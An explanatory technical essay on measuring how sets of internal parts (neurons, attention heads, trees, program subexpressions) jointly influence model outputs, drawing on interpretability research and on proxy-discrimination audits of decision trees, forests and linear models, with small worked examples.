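# Measuring the joint influence of sets of internal factors in neural networks and random forests

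## Internal factors, interventions and influence

A machine-learning model is a program that gets most of its details from training on examples, and even the people who trained it usually cannot say why it gave a particular answer. A common way to find out is to change one internal part of the model, run it again and see whether the answer changes. This works well when the answer depends on a single part, but when several parts produce it together, changing any one of them may have no effect, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that none of them matters. The study of joint influence therefore aims to measure how much an output depends on a set of internal parts as a whole, and to find the set that matters among a very large number of possible ones. The problem arises in both neural networks and random forests, although they compute in quite different ways.

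### How a neural network computes

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for each possible label of a picture or each possible next word of a text.

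Transformers, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have some extra structure. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to these lists twice. First come the attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from some token positions to others. Then comes a block of ordinary neurons, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the running total after layer L as

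total after layer L = starting values + the sum, over layers 1 to L, of (attention output + MLP output)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which for a fixed input mostly rescales the terms.) Because the total is a sum, an analyst can remove one head by subtracting its term. But the heads' effects on the output need not add up, because every later head and MLP takes the running total as its input, so removing an early head also changes what the later parts compute.

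### How a random forest computes

A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. The test at the root concerns one input variable, for example whether a person's income exceeds some amount. The result leads left or right to another test, and so on until the path ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. *Neural Random Forests* (2016) describes the tree geometrically. The root represents the whole space of possible inputs, and each split divides a region into two that do not overlap. The leaves are boxes that together fill the space, so every input falls in exactly one leaf.

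A random forest is a collection of such trees, often hundreds. Training gives each tree a different random sample of the data and restricts each split to a random subset of the inputs, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest classifies by taking a vote among its trees and predicts numbers by averaging their outputs.

Neural networks and random forests are similar enough that one set of definitions can serve for both. *Neural Random Forests* shows that a single regression tree (a tree that predicts a number) is identical to a certain neural network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output). One neuron can test which side of a split an input falls on, and another can check whether the results of these tests match the path to a given leaf.

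### Factors, interventions and influence

An *internal factor* is a part of a trained model that the analyst changes as a unit. It can be a neuron, an attention head, a tree, a subtree (one split and everything below it), or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of many neurons). The analyst has to choose which of these to use, because the model does not determine it. Many researchers now prefer directions to single neurons because, as Barez and colleagues explain, one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer.

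An *intervention* replaces the factor's value and runs the rest of the model from there. The new value may be zero, the factor's average over a dataset, or its value on a different input. Researchers call this last kind of replacement activation patching. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, describes it as inserting an activation from one run at the same place in another run and measuring the change in output. A replacement meant to delete the factor is usually called ablation.

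*Influence* is how much, or how often, the output changes when the analyst intervenes. A claim about influence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which observation alone does not support. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between picturing a head's attention, which mainly shows which words the head attended to, and removing the head, which shows what the model would have done without it.

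### One factor at a time, on a tiny network

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = 2h₁ + h₂

On the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, the neurons have the values h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3, and the score is 7. To measure the influence of h₁, we set h₁ to zero, leave h₂ at 3 and compute the last line again. The score falls to 3, so h₁ has an influence of 4.

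The influence of 4 depends on the replacement value and the input as well as the neuron. If, instead of zeroing h₁, the analyst replaces it with 1, its value on another input (x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1), the score falls only to 5 and the influence is 2. If the analyst zeroes h₁ but starts from the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, the score doesn't change, because h₁ is already zero there. An influence figure means little without the replacement value, the inputs and the output quantity used to compute it.

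The choice of replacement also causes problems in real models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all the usual replacements on one scale, from the factor's ordinary value to its value on an input with the opposite answer. Zeroing and averaging fall at different points on this scale for different prompts, so two analysts who both say they "removed" a neuron may have changed its value by quite different amounts.

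### Why one factor at a time is not enough

Now let the same network answer "yes" when the score is at least 2 and "no" otherwise. On the first input, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the interventions give these results:

| Neurons set to zero | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | yes |
| h₁ | 3 | yes |
| h₂ | 4 | yes |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | no |

Either neuron alone is enough to trigger the "yes", so the answer reverses only when both are removed. Testing the neurons one at a time would therefore suggest that neither has any influence on the answer, even though nothing else produces it.

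The two neurons' separate influences on the score are 4 and 3, and their joint influence is the sum, 7. But the threshold makes them interchangeable in their effect on the answer. Whether a set of factors has an effect beyond its members' separate effects therefore depends partly on which output the analyst measures.

A random forest has a built-in threshold because it decides by majority vote. If five trees all vote "yes", changing two votes still leaves a three-to-two majority, so the answer changes only when a third vote changes. In this case, no single tree or pair of trees has any influence on the answer, but every set of three does.

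Language models behave similarly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attention heads, the "name movers", that help write the correct name. The output quantity is the right name's score minus the wrong name's, which is 2.57 in the intact model. Removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

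One might hope to spot such backups in advance by measuring single parts more carefully. Gong and colleagues prove that this can be impossible. A small example of the same kind shows why. Let a neuron s have the value 1, let b = max(0, 1 − 2s), let n be a neuron that is always zero, and let the output be s + b + n. In the intact model b and n are both zero. Zeroing either one does nothing, and a small nudge to either one moves the output by the same amount. But if the analyst zeroes s, then b rises to 1 and the output does not move. Zeroing b as well brings the output down to 0, whereas zeroing n instead leaves it at 1. So b is a backup for s and n is dead weight, and no score that uses only their separate activations, derivatives and removal effects in the intact model can tell them apart. (The influence of s on its own is zero as well, so the one-at-a-time test misses the main part along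 with its backup.)

Researchers disagree about whether real backups are dormant in this strict sense. Ahmad and colleagues think that many are active all along. In four language models that had to judge statements true or false, they gradually reduced the signal in the one or two neurons that accounted for most of the verdict, and measured the contributions of 81 directions later in the network. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. On this view, removing the main neuron reduces opposition that was already present. The test favours a smooth response over a sudden switch, though it does not prove that the response is exactly linear. Seven of the ten GPT-2 small heads that they could test on the name task showed the same kind of opposition. If backups generally work this way, an analyst has some chance of finding them in the intact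 model, and the impossibility proof describes a worst case. The measured influence of the main part would still be too low.

### Where the question arose

The question of joint influence came up first for the inputs of a model, in research on automated decisions about people. In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed a family of measures for it. The analyst picks a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women whom a hiring system approves, and replaces one input i for every person with a random draw from the data. The influence of the input is the difference:

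influence of i = Q(original inputs) − Q(inputs with i replaced)

The random draw breaks the link between that input and all the others, which separates influence from correlation. In one test, they trained a classifier to predict income from US census data, with and without gender as an input. The correlation between gender and the classifier's outcome barely changed (0.218 with gender, 0.215 without, for logistic regression). The influence of gender fell from 0.036 to zero, as it should when gender is not an input.

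The definition is the same for a set of inputs, except that the analyst replaces all of them at once and draws the new values jointly, so that they keep their usual relations to one another. Datta and colleagues motivate this with a classifier that outputs "yes" only for people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing age alone or income alone doesn't change the "no", but changing both can. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined in the census data, no single input had any influence.

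They define the marginal influence of an input on a set as the influence of the set with that input minus the influence of the set without it. They then average this difference over all the orders in which the inputs could be added one by one. The average is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Calculating it exactly is generally intractable, so they estimate it by sampling. The final reports give each input one number. The method can therefore measure any set that the analyst names, but it does not search for influential sets, and it treats the model as a black box. Some of the models in the experiments were forests of decision trees, but the analysis does not examine the individual trees.

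Two years later, Sen and Datta worked with other researchers to measure the influence of neurons inside a network. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) splits an image-recognition network in two at a chosen layer. The first half computes activations from the picture, and the second computes the output from those activations. This is an early example of what later sections call a program decomposition. The influence of a neuron is the derivative of the output with respect to its activation, averaged over a chosen collection of pictures. For the score of the tiny network above, the derivative is 2 for h₁ and 1 for h₂ on every input. It measures the response to a small change in the activation, which can differ considerably from the response to removing the neuron.

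This research forms sets only by ranking factors individually and keeping the top ones. Leino and colleagues rank the 4,096 neurons of one layer by their separate influences on a class, keep those with the strongest positive and negative values, and switch off the rest. The method worked well for their purpose. For the class "sloth bear", the full network recognised 36 percent of the relevant pictures and the reduced one 75 percent, with no false alarms in either case. Choosing the neurons by activity instead gave only 44 percent, which is decent evidence that activity is a poor substitute for influence. But nobody measured whether the chosen neurons duplicated one another or worked only in combination, and a ranking of this kind cannot distinguish the backup b from the useless n. *Influence-directed Explanations for Machine Learning* (2018), a doctoral dissertation from the same university,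 Carnegie Mellon, lists how models combine many inputs as one of two major challenges in explaining them.

By 2018, this line of research could measure the influence of sets of inputs and of single neurons, but not of sets of internal factors. Measuring such sets requires deciding what counts as a factor. This choice matters because two neurons that back each other up under one division of the network may belong to a single factor under another. The analyst also has to decide how to measure a given set, which involves the same choices of replacement, input and output that already complicated the case of one neuron. Finding the right set is difficult too. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form too many combinations to test them all, and where backups exist, testing the heads one by one may not reveal which combinations to try.

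## Dividing a model into parts: program decomposition

Before analysts can measure the influence of a set of internal factors, they have to decide what the factors are. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) developed a general way to do this for any model that can be written as a program. They started from a privacy problem. In 2012 the American retailer Target was criticized for using customers' shopping histories to predict which of them were pregnant, and marketing baby products to them. Deleting pregnancy from a model's inputs doesn't prevent this, because it can be predicted from purchases. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* therefore looks for *proxy use*, a computation inside the model whose result closely tracks the protected information and affects the output. Their companion paper from the same year, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, applies the same definitions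 to race and gender.

### An intermediate computation and the rest of the program

A decomposition of a program p is a triple (p₁, X, p₂) such that

p = [p₁/X]p₂

The notation on the right means: take the program p₂, which contains a placeholder X, and write p₁ wherever X stands. The result has to be p. For example, let p be "if x + y ≤ 0 then 1, else 0". One decomposition has p₁ = x + y, and p₂ is then "if X ≤ 0 then 1, else 0". So p₁ is the internal factor, and p₂ is the part that the analyst runs again after changing the factor's value. (The paper also uses X for the model's inputs. From here on, the placeholder is U, and X stands for the inputs of one person drawn at random from the population.)

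The influence of p₁ is a probability:

ι(p₁, p₂) = Pr[ p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′)) ]

X and X′ are two people drawn independently. The analyst runs the model on the first person, but replaces their value of p₁ with the value computed for the second. Influence is how often this changes the output. This is the 2016 measure of input influence applied to an intermediate result instead of an input, and it amounts to activation patching with a randomly chosen source input.

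The other half of the definition measures how closely p₁ tracks the protected information Z. It uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits; H(U|Z) is the uncertainty about U that remains once we know Z. The association is

d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U|Z) + H(Z|U)] / H(U, Z)

The association measure is 1 when U and Z determine each other and 0 when they are independent. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 does not change it. Datta and colleagues require prediction in both directions because almost any trait can be predicted from enough inputs taken together, so a one-way test would flag nearly every learnt model.

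A model has *(ε, δ)-proxy use* of Z if at least one decomposition has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ. The influence condition matters most for joint influence in general, while the association condition is a way to decide which influential computations deserve attention.

### One small tree, worked through

A tree modelled on one of the paper's examples shows how the two measures work together. Let B mean that a customer bought products that go with pregnancy, and E that the customer usually looks at advertisements. The program is

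p = if B then (if E then ad, else no ad) else (if E then no ad, else ad)

Suppose that half the customers satisfy B and half satisfy E, independently, and that B holds for exactly the pregnant customers. The retailer then advertises to pregnant customers who will look and to other customers who won't. The ads to the second group are wasted, but they make the advertising rates equal. Half the pregnant customers and half the others get an ad, so the output has no association with pregnancy. Someone who saw only inputs and outcomes, and checked the outcomes for a link with pregnancy, wouldn't find one.

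To test B, we replace it with U, which gives "if U then (if E then ad, else no ad) else (if E then no ad, else ad)". Changing U reverses the output for every customer. Two customers' values of B differ half the time, so the influence is 0.5. B and pregnancy determine each other, so both conditional entropies are zero and the association is 1. The tree therefore has (1, 0.5)-proxy use of pregnancy.

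| Intermediate computation p₁ | Influence | Association with pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| test B | 0.5 | 1 |
| whole tree | 0.5 | 0 |
| the branch for buyers, or the branch for non-buyers | 0.25 | 0 |
| test E, in one branch only | 0.25 | 0 |
| test E, in both branches at once | 0.5 | 0 |

The values of 0.25 arise because only half the customers reach a given branch, and nothing inside that branch can affect the output for the others. In general, the influence of p₁ is the share of customers whose run reaches it, multiplied by how often a new value changes the output for those customers.

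Real proxies are less exact. If purchases and pregnancy agreed for 90 percent of customers in each group, the association would fall from 1 to about 0.36, so values that look low can still mean a fairly strong link. In one experiment, Datta and colleagues trained a tree on US census data to predict income and looked for proxies for marital status. They removed the most obvious one, a variable recording family relationships, and retrained the tree. The new tree contained a new proxy, an expression that combined age, sex and capital losses, with an association and an influence of 0.1 each.

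In the companion paper, Datta and colleagues analysed a real case in which the parts of a tree are more closely associated with minority status than the whole. The tree was a promotion rule for firefighters in New Haven, the subject of the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The rule's result had an association of 0.044 with minority status, while its separate branches for lieutenants and captains had 0.051 and 0.060. The case is more an illustration than a finding, because it covers only 118 people and the differences are small.

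### Why the wording of the program matters

One might prefer a definition that ignores how someone wrote the program and looks only at which output goes with which input. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can have all four of these properties:

- *Explicit use*: if Z is itself an input and affects the output, the model uses Z.
- *Preprocessing*: if a model uses Z, it still does after we replace one of its inputs with a calculation from the other inputs that always gives the same value.
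- *Dummy*: adding or dropping an input that has no effect on the output makes no difference.
- *Independence*: if the inputs are independent of Z, the model does not use Z.

For the proof, let X and Z be independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let Y = X ⊕ Z, which is 1 if X and Z differ and 0 if they match. Any two of X, Y and Z are independent, but together they determine the third.

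1. The model Y ⊕ Z uses Z, by explicit use. By the dummy property, it still does if we add X as an input that has no effect.
2. We replace Y with X ⊕ Z, which always has the same value. By preprocessing, the resulting model, X ⊕ Z ⊕ Z, uses Z.
3. The two Zs cancel, so the output is just X. Z now has no effect, and by the dummy property we can drop it. So the model that simply outputs X uses Z.
4. X is independent of Z, so by independence this model does not use Z, which is a contradiction.

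Given the theorem, one must either give up a property or stop treating two programs as the same because they compute the same function. Datta and colleagues chose the second option. Their definition keeps a version of every property, but each version concerns the program's text. For instance, the dummy property now lets us drop an input only if the program doesn't mention it. This blocks step 3, because X ⊕ Z ⊕ Z mentions Z.

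The same program also shows that two parts can each have influence separately but none together. If we put a placeholder in the position of one copy of Z and leave the other alone, the output changes whenever the new bit differs from the old, so that copy has an influence of 0.5. The other copy has the same influence. But if we replace both with the same new bit, they cancel again and the influence is zero. This is the reverse of what happens with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

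Because the definition depends on the program's text, two programs that behave identically can get different verdicts. Someone who wants to hide a proxy may therefore be able to do so by rewriting the program. Datta and colleagues assume that the model's owner isn't trying to do this. The problem is milder for an analyst with no adversary, but it still matters because any claim about which parts of a model are influential is relative to how the model is written.

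### What the search finds and what it misses

For each expression in the program, the search computes the influence and association of every non-empty subset of the expression's occurrences and reports those that pass both thresholds. Datta and colleagues prove that it finds every case that meets their definition and reports no others. As a check, they trained one tree to predict students' alcohol use and inserted it at random positions in another tree that predicted grades. The search found it every time. The companion paper cautions that the search is complete only relative to a definition that does not cover every kind of indirect discrimination.

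Because the search covers expressions inside other expressions, it can also narrow a proxy down to a smaller expression. In a tree that predicted contraceptive use from a 1987 Indonesian survey, an expression combining education, age and number of children was a proxy for religion. The education test alone was more closely associated with religion and had nearly as much influence.

Once someone has judged a proxy inappropriate, a repair procedure replaces it, or an expression close to it, with a constant. In the experiment with the inserted tree, the repaired model's agreement with the original fell linearly as the proxy's influence rose. The measured influence was therefore a good predictor of how much a repair would change the model, at least in these trees.

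The method handles some computations that a program spreads over several places, such as repeated copies of an expression. In the advertising tree, each copy of test E has an influence of 0.25, and the search also tries both copies together and finds an influence of 0.5. This matters for forests, where the same expression often appears in several trees.

If a computer adds x₁ + x₂ + x₃ from left to right, x₁ + x₂ is an intermediate result and x₁ + x₃ is not, although the order is unimportant. Datta and colleagues' software therefore treats x₁ + (x₂ + x₃) and (x₁ + x₃) + x₂ as equivalent and considers both pairs. Suppose the three terms are independent fair bits and the output is "yes" when at least two of them are 1. Then each term alone has an influence of 0.25, and x₁ + x₃ has an influence of 0.375, which is more than either term's influence but less than the two added together. A forest's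 output is also a sum over its trees, so the same rule lets the search treat any set of whole trees as one intermediate computation.

But the search misses sets made up of different expressions in different places. This is a serious gap because most parts of a large tree have little influence on their own. If each test sends half the people left and half right, only about one person in 32 reaches a given subtree five levels down, so that subtree's influence can't exceed about 0.03, whatever it computes.

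The search can miss stand-ins for race that are spread across several trees. In a hypothetical forest, five trees vote on loan applications, and all of them approve anyone with a high income. For applicants with low incomes, each tree uses a different stand-in for race, such as a list of postcodes or schools. Suppose that applicants are split equally between two racial groups, that half of each group has a low income, and that every stand-in matches race exactly. Each stand-in then has an association of 1 but an influence of zero, because changing one vote leaves a majority of at least four to one. A set of three whole trees has an influence of 0.375, but its association with race is only about 0.21 because its result also depends on income. With thresholds of, say, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the search reports nothing.

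Replacing three of the stand-ins at once with their values for a second applicant changes three votes and reverses the decision when the first applicant has a low income and the second belongs to the other racial group, which happens a quarter of the time. The three stand-ins therefore have a joint influence of 0.25 and an association of 1, far above both thresholds. Datta and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that many different proxies, each with little influence, can have a lot of influence together. They suggest allowing a collection of terms to count as a proxy, but warn that this would enlarge the search space, and leave it to future work.

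### From one intermediate computation to several

The extension is easy to write out. Instead of one intermediate computation, we take k of them, none of which lies inside another, and give each its own placeholder:

p = [p₁/U₁, …, pₖ/Uₖ]q

Here q is the rest of the program. The joint influence of the k computations is

ι(p₁, …, pₖ; q) = Pr[ q(X, p₁(X), …, pₖ(X)) ≠ q(X, p₁(X′), …, pₖ(X′)) ]

This definition reduces to the 2017 definition when k = 1. It also covers repeated copies, which are k computations with the same text, and regrouped sums, where q depends only on the total of the k terms.

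All the replacement values come from the same second person X′, which keeps their usual relations to one another, as the 2016 measure did for sets of inputs. In the loan example, if each of the three stand-ins came from a different person, all three would change together only one time in eight, and the measured influence would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06.

We can measure a set's association with Z by treating the list (U₁, …, Uₖ) as a single variable. Suppose U₁ is a perfect proxy for Z and we add an unrelated coin flip U₂. Z no longer determines the pair, so the association drops from 1 to 0.5. Adding members to a set may increase its influence but lower its association, so an analyst looking for proxies can't just take the largest set available.

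In 2017, Datta and colleagues noted that their small programming language could express a deep network, but they thought the resulting programs would be prohibitively large and that deep learning would need new kinds of abstraction. A year later, Leino and colleagues used one such abstraction when they split a network at a chosen layer. The split decomposes the network into many computations at once, treating each activation in the layer as an intermediate computation with its own placeholder, and it doesn't require writing out the arithmetic on either side.

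Leino and colleagues also represent a set of neurons compactly, as a list of ones and zeros with a one for each neuron to keep. They multiply the layer's activations by this list, position by position, and then run the rest of the network. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ such lists, one for each set of neurons. They ranked the neurons by their separate influence and kept only the top of the ranking, so they chose from at most a few million of these sets.

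### How many decompositions a model has

Even without collections of unrelated terms, some models have a very large number of decompositions. Datta and colleagues give the following bounds, which leave out constant factors:

| Model | Bound on decompositions | Size of the bound in an example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with f coefficients | 2ᶠ | f = 30: about 1 billion |
| Decision tree of height h | 2ʰ | h = 10: about 1,000 |
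| Forest of t trees of height h | 2ᵗ × 2ʰ | t = 30, h = 10: about 1 trillion |

The similar formulas hide a big difference. In a linear model, any subset of the terms forms a sum, so each new coefficient doubles the number of decompositions. A tree of height h has up to 2ʰ leaves, so its count grows only in proportion to its size: a tree with twice as many nodes has about twice as many decompositions. The count for a forest explodes because of the factor 2ᵗ, which comes from the sets of whole trees. The product is a generous bound, too. If one adds the sets of whole trees to the subtrees inside single trees, the example comes to roughly a billion, nearly all of it from the choice of trees. (The bounds also assume that no expression has more than a fixed number of copies. An expression with m copies contributes 2ᵐ − 1 decompositions by itself.)

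These counts largely determine how long the search takes. In tests on 2,000 people from the census data, with trees, forests and logistic regressions (linear models for yes-or-no outcomes) of various sizes, the running time grew linearly with the number of decompositions. This helps with a single tree, but not much with a logistic regression, because there the number of decompositions grows exponentially with the size of the model.

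The cost of each test varies as well. A direct calculation of influence compares every person in the data with every other, so doubling the data quadruples the work. For trees and forests, Datta and colleagues brought this down to linear growth, partly by skipping people who never reach the expression and partly because a tree's expressions have few distinct values. The logistic regression did not benefit and stayed quadratic. (Sampling pairs of people is another way to save time.)

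### Two meanings of a "richer" decomposition

Datta and colleagues call for a stronger, more flexible notion of decomposition. Two quite different changes would fit that description, and they are easy to confuse.

One option is to keep the same parts but test sets of them. In the loan example, testing sets of the five stand-ins raises the number of tests from 5 to 31. Sixteen of those sets, the ones with at least three members, change the outcome, so the method now finds what it missed when it tested each stand-in singly. But the search grows quickly, because n parts form 2ⁿ sets (counting the empty one). A forest of 30 trees with about 1,000 subtrees each would have up to roughly 2^30,000 sets of subtrees.

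The other change is to choose better parts. The five stand-ins always agree in this population, so the analyst can write another program that computes the signal once and passes it to all five trees. This program makes the same decisions and contains a single part with an association of 1 and an influence of 0.25, which one test is enough to find. The dependence on wording that looked like a defect in our discussion of the theorem is useful here, because it lets the analyst choose a wording in which a single part has the influence.

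However, finding better parts may be as hard as the original search, and researchers now often try to learn them from data. The new program may also match the old one only on the population at hand. For example, if an applicant's postcode and school suggest different races, the original trees give conflicting results, but the rewritten ones can't. Merging parts into groups can also exclude influential sets. Putting twelve parts into four groups reduces the number of candidate sets from 4,096 to 16, but an influential set made up of one part from each group is no longer among them.

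The number of candidates isn't the only thing that makes a search expensive, though, as later work on linear regression showed. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, describe the 2017 approach as prohibitively expensive at scale. A linear regression predicts a number, Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. The earlier method either includes a term in p₁ or leaves it out. Yeom and colleagues also allow fractions of terms:

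P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every αᵢ between 0 and 1

This includes all the old subsets and adds infinitely many new candidates, but it also turns the search into a geometry problem. Since the output is a number, they measure influence by the squared change in it, which on average is proportional to the variance of P. They divide by the variance of Ŷ so that the whole model has an influence of 1. The association is the squared correlation of P with Z. If we picture each variable as an arrow whose squared length is its variance, then P has a strong association with Z when its arrow lies inside a narrow cone around the line through Z's arrow. The task is to find the longest arrow in the cone that some choice of the αs can produce.

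The exact problem isn't convex, so existing solvers may get stuck and can't guarantee the best answer. The paper therefore also solves a simpler version, which replaces the length of P with the total length of its terms, which is never smaller. If this version finds nothing above the threshold, the model has no proxy, but anything it does find may be a false alarm. On data from the Chicago police, it overestimated influence by a factor of about three or four. Both versions ran in under a second.

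The method could then find combinations of inputs that examining each input separately would miss. Yeom and colleagues trained a model with 90 inputs to predict rates of violent crime in American communities. The model's terms have about 10²⁷ possible subsets. One combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 with a community's racial make-up, compared with 0.73 for the most strongly associated single input, and its influence was 0.34. Another combination had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5. The second combination varied far more than the model's output because the remaining terms cancelled most of its variation.

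This speed depends on the model being linear, because a short formula then gives the influence of any combination. A forest's vote and the layers of a deep network have no comparable formula, so the analyst usually has to intervene on a set to learn its joint influence.

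## Measuring the joint effect of a chosen set

An analyst may want to know how much a chosen set of parts, such as three attention heads, matters together. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, illustrates activation patching with three runs of a language model. The first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", the second completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the first. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough, in this context, to carry the difference between the two prompts.

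To measure the joint effect of a set, the analyst copies several activations into the same run. Each one stays at its copied value, even if another member of the set lies in an earlier layer and would normally affect it. Later parts outside the set recompute their values as usual. The result depends on the output measured, the replacement values, whether those values all come from one input, and the prompt used in the run that receives them.

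### The output and the replacement values

For language models, the usual outputs are the gap between the scores of two candidate words, the accuracy on a task, and the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of all possible next words change. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports both KL divergence and accuracy, because some researchers think that KL divergence gives too much weight to words unrelated to the task. A score gap ignores every word but two. Accuracy involves a threshold, which can create interactions that the underlying scores don't have, as in the two-neuron network that answered "yes" or "no". Averaging over inputs can also hide an effect. If removing a set raises the score on half the inputs and lowers it equally on the other half, the average change is zero even though the output changed on every input.

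Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it may be far from anything the part normally produces. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, a neuron's ordinary value on a prompt counts as +1, its value on a prompt with the opposite answer counts as −1, and the midpoint counts as 0. If one neuron's two values are 5 and 3, zeroing it puts it at −4 on this scale, well past the opposite answer. If another's are 2 and −2, zeroing it puts it at the midpoint. Zeroing both neurons together therefore strongly reverses the signal in the first and removes it from the second. The straight-line response that Ahmad and colleagues found in later parts of the network holds only between +1 and −1, and levels off beyond −1.

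*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes that replacing a part with its average over a dataset reduces the risk of unusual values. Replacing several parts this way can still produce an unusual combination. Suppose two neurons mark a noun as singular or plural, so that their values are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), equally often. Their averages are (0.5, 0.5), a pair that no real sentence produces. Drawing a replacement for each neuron from a different sentence gives (0, 0) or (1, 1) half the time, and no real sentence produces these either. Drawing both replacements from the same sentence always gives a real pair.

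Even a joint draw may not be consistent with the rest of the model. If a third neuron outside the set also encodes whether the noun is singular, replacing the first two can leave the model with contradictory information. Every partial replacement carries this risk, which is hard to rule out because the analyst seldom knows which parts carry the same information. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) checked three popular methods for such effects: shifting activations by the average difference between two classes, rebuilding them from learned features with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping learned directions between inputs. The paper compares the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. With all three methods, the altered activations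 were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. This happened even where the interventions changed behaviour as intended, so a successful intervention does not prove that the model was in a normal state.

The remaining choice is the direction of the replacement. *Noising* starts from the clean run, which shows the behaviour of interest, and puts in values from a corrupted run on an altered prompt. *Denoising* starts from the corrupted run and puts in clean values. The Eiffel Tower experiment used denoising. The two directions can give very different results for the same set, and pairs are the simplest case that shows why.

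### Interaction between two parts

Let e(S) be the drop in the output when the analyst replaces every part in the set S, starting from the clean run. The interaction between two parts A and B is

interaction(A, B) = e(AB) − e(A) − e(B)

The table gives four cases in which A and B are each 0 or 1. In the first three, both have the clean value 1 and the analyst replaces them with 0. In the last, the clean values are A = 1 and B = 0, and the analyst flips them. The clean output is 1 in every case.

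| Rule for the output | e(A) | e(B) | e(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of halves: 0.5A + 0.5B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| AND: 1 if both are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR: 1 if at least one is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| XOR: 1 if exactly one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The interaction is also the change in B's effect once A has been replaced, because e(AB) − e(A) is the effect of replacing B after A. Under OR, B's effect rises from 0 to 1. Under AND, it falls from 1 to 0, because replacing A has already lowered the output and replacing B can't lower it further. A negative interaction therefore doesn't mean that the parts work against each other, since under AND neither part can produce the output without the other.

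XOR is the case where testing only the whole set would mislead, because the two changes cancel, like the two copies of Z in the program X ⊕ Z ⊕ Z. The same numbers can also arise purely from states that never occur on real inputs. Suppose neurons A and C agree on every real input, and the output is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. The output is therefore always 1 on real inputs. But if the analyst copies A alone from an input where both neurons have the other value, they disagree and the output drops to 0. The same happens with C alone, while copying both restores the agreement. So e(A) = 1, e(C) = 1 and e(AC) = 0, which gives an interaction of −2 that has no bearing on the model's behavior on real inputs.

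With denoising, the signs reverse. A and B both start at 0. Under AND, restoring one of them gains nothing and restoring both gains 1, so the interaction is +1. Under OR, restoring either one gains 1 and so does restoring both, so the interaction is −1. The reversal is exact only if nothing but A and B differs between the two runs, and in a real network many other parts differ too.

### What noising and denoising miss

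Chen and colleagues developed a method that uses this asymmetry to classify connections. They describe a network as a graph in which each edge carries one part's output to a later part, and they sort the edges entering a part into AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER sums its inputs. Noising one edge at a time recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, because the remaining OR edge keeps the output high. Denoising recovers OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates.

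How many of the difficult gate's edges are missed depends on the search method. In an OR gate with edges from A₁ and A₂, a greedy noising search corrupts one edge first and leaves it corrupted because the output doesn't change. Corrupting the other edge then breaks the gate, so the search keeps only the edge it tests second. Methods that use derivatives to estimate each edge's effect, with all the other edges clean, miss both.

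The remedy is to run both procedures. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with three search methods: ACDC (which searches greedily), EAP (which uses derivatives) and EdgePruning (which learns which edges to keep). The tasks were completing the Mary-and-John sentences, ending a year range with a later year, and choosing between words such as "themselves" and "herself".

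To check the labels for the name task, they removed either one edge or two edges entering the same part, 30 times for each part. Removing a second AND edge added little damage, removing a single OR edge did almost nothing, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The single-edge results partly follow from how the labels were assigned, but the labelling never used pairs, so the pair results are a fairly good test of the labels.

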